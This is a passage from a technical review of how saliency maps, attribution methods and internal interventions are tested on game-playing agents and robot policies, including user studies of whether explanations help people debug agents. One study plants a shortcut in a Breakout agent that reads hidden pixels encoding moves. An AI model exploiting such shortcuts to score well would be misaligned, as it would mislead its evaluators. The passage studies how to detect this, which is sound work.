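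Coverings still cause problems in newer networks. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a classifier of breast scans. They covered the most important patches first, so a lower area under the curve was better. When they used a black far outside the scans' normal range of brightness, a random order scored 0.355 and the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead removed patches from the network's attention calculation, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. A poor choice of covering can therefore make a good method look no better than a random order. Removing patches works for transformers, which can skip a patch, but not for the convolutional Atari network, which has to process every position on the screen.

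### Changing the game instead of the picture

Neither of these tests can establish whether an agent has learned the strategy that people infer from a map. The survey in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, suggests that researchers rarely checked this. In all 46 claims collected from 11 papers, researchers interpreted a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on. In 40 of them, they also proposed how the agent used it. Only 3 claims came with further evidence, and for one of these the evidence was more saliency maps from additional games. Researchers tested the other two by changing what was on the screen.

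Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. It's unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver.

Atrey and colleagues explain the weakness of saliency maps with a causal diagram, which in simplified form is

game state → pixels → network's outputs → action → next game state

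The game's program draws the screen from the game state, which contains facts such as the position of the ball and the number of bricks left. Most saliency methods change the pixels but not the game state, so the network receives an image that the program would never have drawn. To learn how an agent responds to a tunnel in the wall, one should move the tunnel in the game state and let the program draw the new screen.

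An intervention can easily change too much. Teleporting the player to test the importance of its position also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They prefer changes that preserve the concept under test, such as reflecting the whole scene across a line of symmetry.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" also recommends that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour this leads to. For example, a claim about Breakout might be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a half-finished tunnel, so it aims the ball there. If this is right, the salience should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

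### Moved tunnels, altered scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims based on saliency maps using Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that let experimenters edit the game state. They trained their agents with A2C and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps for each altered state.

The experiment in Breakout tested the claim about tunnels. In the original frame, the map showed strong salience around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing it. The salience weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left, and mirroring the entire scene. The original pattern of salience still didn't reappear at the new tunnel.

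This is good evidence against the claim that the map had revealed a general ability to aim at tunnels, but it doesn't determine what went wrong. The agent may have learned to use a tunnel in only one place, in which case the map could be a fair description of a narrow skill. Or the agent may recognise all tunnels, and the map may be a poor guide to that ability. Editing the game state avoids impossible images, but the results may still be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always digs on the same side, for example, would rarely have seen a mirrored wall in training.

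In Amidar, where the player has to cover a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent may have been using the score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran each version 50 times and followed the first 1,000 steps.

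All four changes reduced the agent's reward, to different degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the salience of the score over time was almost the same as in the unaltered game. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

The map correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score display, since altering the score affected its play. But the salience hardly varied with how much each alteration harmed the agent's play, so nobody could have used it to predict which changes to the score would be harmful.

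The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to notice nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and salience over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They conclude that there was no correlation for any of the five enemies, but this is slightly too strong. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, which is the expected direction and very unlikely to be chance. For another it was 0.119, in the wrong direction but also significant. (They also print −0.298 for a third enemy, but the p-value of 0.35 beside it implies a correlation of about −0.03.)

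They then moved the enemies closer to the player or farther away. The correlations were now between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. Judging by the p-values, they had only about 100 to 150 measurements for each enemy, so they may have missed a weak effect, though not a strong one. The enemy's correlation of −0.275 weakened to −0.028, which suggests that something other than distance had caused most of the original correlation.

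Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their experiments support this, though they studied only two games, with one algorithm, and chose the claims to test by watching the agents play. Huber and colleagues object that both the hypotheses and the tests depend on manual inspection, which makes it hard to compare methods systematically with this approach.

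It also needs a simulator that the researcher can edit. Atrey and colleagues note that carefully editing the pixels can sometimes achieve the same effect, but takes more work. They also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. Its memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator on all 64 games it supports. Since every step from the joystick to the screen is known, researchers can check whether an attribution method identifies the byte of memory that set a pixel's colour. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only that this is feasible, in a small study of how joystick movements affect the screen. The gradients come from a smoothed version of the machine, and a method that works on a hand-written program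 might still fail on a trained network.

### Predicting actions from attributions

One reply to the criticism of saliency maps is that the fault lies with the people reading them, who combine the heat map with what they know about the game and invent a story. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the human reader with a fixed rule.

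Their rule first calculates a separate attribution for each action. It then assigns each object on the screen to the action to which the object contributes most. A pellet to the west of Pac-Man, for example, would normally count toward going west. The rule either counts only the objects within a certain distance of the player or gives nearby objects more weight, and it predicts the action with the highest total. *Agreement* is the share of frames in which this prediction matches the action the agent took.

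In a simplified Pac-Man game with four possible moves, the weighted vote reached an agreement of 0.68 when it used occlusion and 0.65 when it used SARFA. With plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, agreement was only 0.27 to 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The input was a set of grids of zeros and ones marking where each object was, so a small change to an input number had no meaning in the game. This may be why the gradient methods did so badly.

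With ordinary Atari screens, the gap mostly closed. The best agreement, using a distance limit, was 0.40 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.38 in Space Invaders and 0.46 in Breakout, so even the best attributions led to the wrong action more than half the time. In the same games, plain gradients reached 0.33, 0.38 and 0.44, and occlusion reached 0.40, 0.34 and 0.46.

Some of these errors probably come from the voting rule. Objects vote separately, so the rule can't represent an action that depends on a combination of them. In the Pac-Man games only food could vote, so turning away from food to escape a ghost would count as an error. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues reported agreement at the distance limit where it was highest, which slightly inflates the results. Agreement should also be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action, which can be high for agents that repeat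 themselves.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They altered all the features at a given distance from the player across 6,000 states of Pac-Man and recorded how often the agent changed its action. Altering distant features rarely changed the action. Some of the attribution maps therefore fail this intervention test, because they gave very high scores to food and ghosts far across the maze.

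### Attention over the course of training

Beylier and colleagues set out to answer Atrey's criticism by using the maps differently. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, averaged the totals over 50 fixed frames, and repeated this throughout training, instead of interpreting a few frames from one finished agent. They call an object's share of the relevance "attention", although their agents have no attention layers. Because the frames stay the same, any change in these shares must come from the network's weights, not from the outlines of the objects.

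Researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, relevance first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle in all of the agents, before their scores had noticeably improved. The bricks later ended up with about 60 percent of the relevance in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the distribution of returns, but only about 20 percent in agents trained with A2C or PPO.

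Beylier and colleagues tested a prediction based on this difference by changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which affected a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

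This is some of the best evidence in favour of saliency maps for agents, because the experiment could have shown the maps to be wrong and the control rules out a general sensitivity to new colours. It's more convincing for the agents that failed than for those that didn't, because an A2C agent might rely on the positions of the bricks and tolerate a different colour. The size of the share isn't a direct measure of how much reward an agent would lose, since a share of 20 percent coincided with no loss.

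Atrey and colleagues used an A2C agent in the tunnel experiment, and A2C is one of the algorithms that gave little relevance to the bricks. A DQN agent might have behaved differently when the tunnel moved, but this is speculation, since the two studies used different saliency methods.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues varied the rewards across three versions of Pong: one with a single ball, one with an extra ball that earned nothing, and one in which both balls earned rewards. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of two balls. Agents mostly went for the ball that had received more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes played it, which their score alone would not have revealed.

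The comparison was harder to interpret in a task where a simulated arm had to press buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons gave more relevance to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones, which suggests that the agents with fixed buttons had memorised the positions. But the agents with moving buttons also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the extra relevance could be a sign of unfinished learning instead of a better strategy.

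The main patterns in Breakout and Pong reappeared in saliency maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. All of these comparisons are between groups of agents. They make it more credible that DQN agents rely on bricks more than A2C agents do, but an engineer who wants to know why one agent made a particular mistake still has only one map of one frame.

### Robot policies in 2026

Most recent tests concern *vision-language-action policies*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These policies learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. But the policies face the same difficulty as a game-playing agent, because each movement changes the next camera image.

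Some of the tests use better controls than the earlier work on Atari. In *See like a Robot* (2026), a policy that receives the three-dimensional position of each pixel did worse at eight pick-and-place tasks when the researchers masked the target object and the robot. The policy succeeded 51.5 percent of the time when they moved the same mask to an irrelevant place, and 52.5 percent when they masked the same number of scattered pixels. The damage therefore came from what the mask covered rather than from masking itself. The gradient maps also highlighted the target, but the researchers chose the masked regions by object, so the result only loosely supports the maps.

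Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, masked the regions ranked highest in the saliency maps. They compared their own method, which combines attention weights with gradients, to one that uses only attention weights. In the first test, the robot acted on the full image, and they recorded how much masking would have changed its next movements. In the second, the robot acted on the masked image throughout the task, with a new map each time it looked at the scene. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the second test on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO. For the attention-only method, it gives the results of the better version.

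| Share of image masked | Meta-World, random | Attention | GRAF-VLA | LIBERO, random | Attention | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 6.6 | 80.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 33.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 52.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both methods did much better than random masks, in contrast to the worst results on Atari. On Meta-World, GRAF-VLA found the regions that mattered most for completing the task. But the attention method did better in the test of the robot's next movements, with a change of 15.12 against 14.75 when 20 percent of the image was masked. The map that better explains the next movement is therefore not always the one that better explains success. Tuning could account for part of the reversal, because Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA on task success and left the attention method at its published settings.

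Their maps also highlighted corners of the image that were irrelevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole image in patches that contain little information of their own. If so, a corner patch's high score can accurately reflect its role in the network's calculation, even though a person would learn nothing by looking at that corner of the scene.

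Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, attributed task success directly to inputs. They divided each of 30 robot tasks into three to six phases and treated each type of input in each phase as one component. The four types were the main camera, the wrist camera, the robot's sense of its own position, and the instruction. They estimated each component's Shapley value for completing the task by rerunning the robot with different components replaced. A task with five phases has 20 components and takes 2,688 runs, using 128 random orders of the components.

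Kim and Park tested the rankings by replacing the top one to five components and measuring the loss of success. On a scale where higher is better, the Shapley ranking scored 0.81, a ranking by the immediate change in the robot's movements scored 0.67, and a random ranking scored 0.28. The Shapley ranking had an advantage in this test because they had calculated it from the same kind of runs, with the same replacement inputs. A ranking made by replacing one component at a time scored 0.78, which was not clearly worse than the Shapley ranking. But when they kept only the top components and replaced everything else, the Shapley ranking scored 0.104 and the one-at-a-time ranking scored 0.017.

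Kim and Park also repeated the attribution using average images, grey images, blur and noise as replacements for the camera picture. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.82, and there was no reversal like the one on Atari. Coarse components probably help, because removing a whole camera for a whole phase takes away much the same information whatever replaces the picture, whereas the effect of removing a few pixels can depend heavily on what replaces them. However, components this coarse mean that the ranking identifies a camera and not an object.

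Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked each policy's internal access to the image or the text while it chose its movements. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the success rate of a policy called π0.5 fell from 98.5 percent to zero without the image, but was 99 percent without the text. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 75.5 percent to 44 percent without the image and to zero without the text. A map of the image alone can't show how much a policy depends on the text. Shi and colleagues also found that the policies attended to the right parts of the scene but often ignored small changes to the instruction, so a robot can do the wrong thing with the correct object even when the heat map is centred on it.

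## Studies of whether attributions help people predict and debug agents

A saliency map is *convincing* if it makes people feel that they understand the agent, and *faithful* if it matches what the network's output depends on. A map that only traces the outlines of objects can be convincing without being faithful. The Amidar agents depended on the score display, so a faithful map of them would highlight it and might look like a mistake.

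Asking experts whether a saliency map looks right therefore tests only whether it is convincing. Puri and colleagues asked three chess players with Elo ratings above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps agreed with the players' choices better than maps from older methods did. But if Stockfish's choice of move had depended on other pieces, a map that correctly highlighted those pieces would have scored badly.

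### Measuring opinions and measuring performance

*Subjective* measures are people's reports about themselves, such as how confident or satisfied they feel. *Objective* measures record what people can do, such as how many of an agent's moves they predict correctly.

*CausalXRL* (2026) is a recent example of the subjective approach. Its participants saw small causal diagrams of what the agents were doing. On average, they rated their understanding of the agents 4.63 out of 5 and their feeling of being able to anticipate the next moves 4.00. All six reported averages are possible with eight participants, so the sample may have been tiny. The researchers took such ratings as a sign of strong trust, but the ratings don't show whether participants could anticipate the moves correctly.

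Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure people's preferences but not whether an explanation serves its purpose. They want studies to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do. A misleading explanation can also change what people do, so studies need to test whether people do better with the explanation than without it.

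For debugging, they propose four main tests.

| Test | Question for the participant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the agent do now? | Can be easy to guess, and says little about long-term plans |
| Goal | Which of several goals is the agent pursuing? | Requires training a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is the agent trying to do over the next few steps? | No agreed way to establish the right answer |
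| Counterfactual | What change to the situation would change the action? | The smallest such change is expensive to find |

The test also limits which explanations a study can compare. An explanation that names the next action, for example, would reveal the answer to the first question. Gyevnar and Towers suggest timing people's answers, which is easy but noisy. For people who work alongside an agent, they also suggest measuring how well the team does and how often its members get in each other's way.

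### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people video clips of Pac-Man that stopped just before a decisive turn. Half of the people then saw three screenshots from each clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The people who saw screenshots predicted 56.5 percent of the turns correctly, and those who saw saliency maps predicted 58.0 percent, which was not a significant difference.

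The maps replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them, so this result suggests that the two were about equally useful. It doesn't show that either was useful, because no group had to rely on the video alone. In one situation, 75 percent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 percent of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. The map group did better in two of the ten situations and worse in one, but none of these differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons.

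Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with *reward decomposition*. Their agent played a simple strategy game and had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. The networks' outputs add up to the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart can show exactly which expected gains and losses make the agent prefer one action. The saliency maps are less direct because they depend on how the network responds to edits to its input, such as turning a friendly object into an enemy.

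The 124 participants were students with no training in AI. Depending on their group, they saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At each of 14 points in the game, they predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, and saw any explanation only afterwards. An explanation could therefore improve only their later predictions, by teaching them how the agent worked. No group showed any sign of such learning.

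Explanations did help people describe the agent at the end of the session. Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts, and people who had seen both the bars and the maps did significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The evidence of a benefit was stronger for the bars (p = 0.012) than for the maps (p = 0.086).

The bars also exposed a bug. The agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had learned its Q-values while still making random moves. The bars accurately showed what the agent predicted, but the prediction was wrong. Only eight people noticed the bug, and all of them had seen the bars. If the bars had made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

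At three of the decision points, people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best. Those who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### Maps as hints for chess players

One type of saliency map, SARFA, clearly helped people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 56.7 percent of the puzzles without a map and 72.4 percent with a SARFA map, and their average time fell from 78 to 67 seconds.

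Players solved fewer puzzles with the older maps than with no maps. They solved only 40.8 percent with maps based on Greydanus's formula and 24.6 percent with maps based on Iyer's. The paper's text describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its results. The paper reports no margins of error, but if the conditions were about equally common, each had around 150 answers, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

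This measure is objective, but it doesn't show how well people understand the agent. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, which is far stronger than the players and had presumably found the solutions, so a map that highlighted the pieces involved in the right move gave players a hint. Someone debugging an agent often needs to recognise that its move is wrong, and a map that steers people so effectively towards the agent's choice might make that harder.

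### Spotting a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether people could find a flaw the researchers had planted in an agent. They added pixels to the Breakout screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained an agent to copy those moves. This agent could score well by reading the added pixels instead of following the game. A control agent, trained the same way but with random values in those pixels, played almost identically.

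The researchers showed videos of both agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, while the number who chose the flawed one fell from 15 to 8. With the maps, 21 students also identified the extra pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information.

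This is the clearest evidence that maps can help with debugging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The flaw involved a fixed spot on the screen that had no role in the game, so a highlight there was easy to interpret. All participants saw the maps in the second round, so some may have changed their minds just from watching the agents again. Even so, 13 of the 31 participants failed to choose the better agent.

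In 2021, Tobias Huber and colleagues ran a larger test with 133 people recruited online. They trained one Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants watched five short clips of each agent. Some people saw clips from random moments, while others saw clips chosen by an algorithm that selected varied moments at which the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than the second-best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

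Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf and earned a bonus for picking the one that scored higher. They also named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. The satisfaction ratings in the table are from this second task.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent chosen | Points for naming objects | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
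|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Choosing better clips helped more than adding maps. No benefit from the maps was statistically significant, although the rise from 54 to 65 percent came close (p = 0.062). With random clips, the maps may have misled people about which objects mattered. Huber's group tested only for an improvement and found p = 0.965, but a one-sided test for harm on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.035.

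Part of the problem was that people ignored or misread the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought widely spread highlights meant that a good agent was considering more information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. But the maps were also flawed. They depended too little on the network's final layers, so they couldn't distinguish well between actions. The study can't separate the effects of unfaithful maps and people misreading them.

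### Identifying what an agent is trying to do

Researchers who train agents on different rewards know what each agent learned to pursue, so they can check whether people's answers about the agents are correct. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used this approach to ask people which of two rewards an agent prioritised, showing them reward bars instead of saliency maps.

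In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) turned goal identification into a general test of explanations. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 people saw 16 game situations, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked which of the four goals that agent had.

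One study compared four types of explanation: a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training, a description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming the next action, and a SARFA saliency map. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident or very confident answers | Correct among those | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
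|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. (This leaves out the "very unconfident" answers because there were only five.) With the description of the next action, only 21 percent of the very confident answers were correct. People rated this explanation almost as understandable as the videos, although their answers were far less accurate with it. They rated the expected rewards as the hardest to understand but had the second-highest accuracy with them.

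That second place is less impressive than it looks. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. They identified it correctly 50.5 percent of the time, but averaged only about 30 percent for the other three agents.

People shown SARFA explanations did no better than guessing at identifying an agent's goal, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often thought the agent that was trying to die was trying to eat dots. However, SARFA was designed to explain single actions rather than to identify goals. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the study had no attention checks after the start, and that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly.

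### What a trust rating measures

Qian and colleagues tested ReShap, which imitates an agent with a simple surrogate, on 50 people. Participants received a decision tree and feature values from Ms. Pac-Man, and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four such questions, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper shows the answers, response times and ratings in charts but gives no overall accuracy or average rating.

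Following a tree's branches correctly shows that someone can read the tree, but it shows that they can predict the original agent only if the tree and the agent agree in those situations. The participants may also have used a different tree from the one in the paper. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the path the paper traces through the tree begins with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81, so the values in the questions aren't enough to take the first step.

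A trust rating measures how willing people say they are to rely on a model, not whether their trust is justified. To test that, a study has to include good and bad agents and check that people trust the good ones more. Huber's group did this by asking people to choose an agent to play for them. Qian and colleagues planned to have people compare clips of the original agent and the surrogate tree, but their report describes only a single rating of the tree. People might rate a misleading tree that looked simple as highly as a reliable one.

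### When highlighting a location is enough

Saliency maps helped most when people had to locate something, such as the planted pixels in Breakout or the pieces involved in a chess move. They helped little or not at all when people had to predict how the agent would respond to the highlighted object. For example, highlighting a ghost doesn't show whether the agent will flee from it or chase it.

Recordings of the agent's behaviour were more useful than attributions. Well-chosen clips improved people's judgements in Huber's study, and a video was the best explanation in the study by Towers and colleagues. Recordings aren't attributions, because they don't identify which part of the network or its input caused the behaviour. But for someone who wants to know an agent's goal, watching it play is probably a better first step than studying its heat maps.

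Except in the case of the planted pixels, none of these studies established that its saliency maps were faithful before showing them to people. Most participants were students or members of the public, whereas the people who debug agents are usually engineers. In Huber's study, participants with AI training picked the better agent more often with maps than without. With selected clips, they averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3 with maps and 1.6 without, but these averages come from only four and five people, respectively.

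## Interventions on units and channels inside trained agents

An agent's response to an object highlighted by a saliency map depends on what the network does after detecting it. Researchers can study this directly because they can read and overwrite every intermediate value in a trained network. They change one internal part, run the rest of the network, and observe what the agent does. These experiments have provided some of the best evidence about what the parts of an agent do, though mostly in small networks and very simple environments.

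### Why a unit is hard to credit

A *feature* here means a property that the network represents internally, such as "there is a ghost nearby". Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that a policy represents far more features than a layer has units. Each unit therefore mixes several features, and each feature is spread over several units, which is called *superposition*.

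Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent ghosts, pellets and walls. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

ghost = (1, 0), pellet = (−0.5, 0.87), wall = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the matching components of that feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only a pellet is present, the readings are correctly 0 for ghost, 1 for pellet and 0 for wall. If a ghost and a pellet are both present, both readings are 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

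Setting the first unit to zero lowers the ghost's reading from 1 to 0, but it also lowers the readings for a pellet or a wall to 0.75. A researcher who tested only frames with ghosts would call this the ghost unit. Setting the second unit to zero leaves the ghost's reading unchanged but makes pellets and walls produce identical activations. The two units represent the pellet in combination, so neither is "the pellet unit".

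### Ablation, resampling and editing

For all three types of intervention, the researcher first runs the network on an observation up to a chosen layer, then replaces some of the activations and runs the remaining layers.

*Ablation* replaces an activation with zero or its average to test whether the network needs it. If two channels carry the same information, ablating only one may have no effect. Zero may also be a value that the unit never takes in normal play, which causes the same problem as a black patch on the screen.

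*Resampling* replaces activations with those from a different observation. If a channel encodes only the goal's position in a maze, copying its activations from another maze with the goal in the same place should change nothing, while copying them from a maze with the goal elsewhere should redirect the agent. The copied values are realistic, but they may not fit with the activations around them.

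*Editing* sets a unit or channel to a value the researcher chooses. A successful edit shows that the unit or channel can control the agent's action, but not that it normally does, because the new value may be far larger than any that occurs in play.

As with changes to the input, running the network once more shows the effect on the action, but measuring the effect on the return requires playing out the episode. A unit that controlled the self-driving car's turn at the first junction would be credited with the turn but not with the length of the journey.

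### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. The agent's network has about 360,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so its value estimate is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level.

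Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Each of the layer's 32 channels gets a score at each position, and the scores add up to the difference between the value estimate and what it would be if the layer's activations were all zero. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns, to reduce the channels to a handful of features. They labelled each feature by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. One responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, and one to enemies moving left. Most features were close to single channels, so superposition seems to have been mild in this layer.

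Attribution scores of this kind can mislead, so the researchers tested them by editing the network. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes everything along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that the layer no longer received the feature. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

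| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is strong evidence about outcomes, because the measure is whether the agent finishes the level, and the damage was specific to the feature. Making the buzzsaws invisible (last row) raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by 12.4, or 39 percent as much. Repeating the edit raised that share to about 50 percent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the researchers did not find.

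Much of the network also remained unexplained. The features came from the third of five convolutional layers, and features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. About three quarters of the parameters are in the fully connected layers that follow. Some scores had an unexpected sign, such as a positive score for a buzzsaw, which Hilton and colleagues suspect is due to correlations. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, the network can add 1 percent to its estimate for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. The estimate is nearly the same either way, but the wall's score changes sign.

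In one case, the network briefly mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, and its value estimate dropped from 94 to 85 percent. Attribution explained the drop, but the mistake did not affect the agent's behavior.

The method depended on people labelling features by hand, in a game with only a few kinds of object. It also depended on varied training levels. Two researchers, who could partly guess which agents were which, judged an average of 84 percent of features to be interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20 percent in agents trained on 100 levels. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed only about 63 percent of new levels, compared with 99 percent for the others. The method may therefore work worst on agents that have memorised their training levels, which most need debugging.

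### Moving the goal inside a maze solver

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a larger network, with 3.5 million parameters, that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were most active at the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from another maze, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent's preferred action changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was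 in the same place.

If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure would be zero. A broader test, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, was less favourable. Resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent when the cheese position was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 randomly selected channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. So the position of the cheese matters only for the channels the researchers chose, but most of the effect of resampling those channels comes from something else. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have chosen channels with an unusually large influence.

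Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding place in the maze. The measure of success was the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

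These averages describe single steps, so they overstate how easily the agent can be steered along a whole path. If every step on a 20-step path has a probability of 0.7, the agent has a 0.08 percent chance of following the path exactly, although it might still reach the end by another route. The experiments measured action probabilities and routes but not reward, so they don't establish how much of the agent's success depends on these channels.

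Another experiment suggests that a single score can't describe what such a part does. The researchers calculated how the cheese changes the layer's activations. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most complete account of a game-playing agent so far concerns a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained this network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The network has 1.29 million parameters and three layers with memory, each of which runs three times per move.

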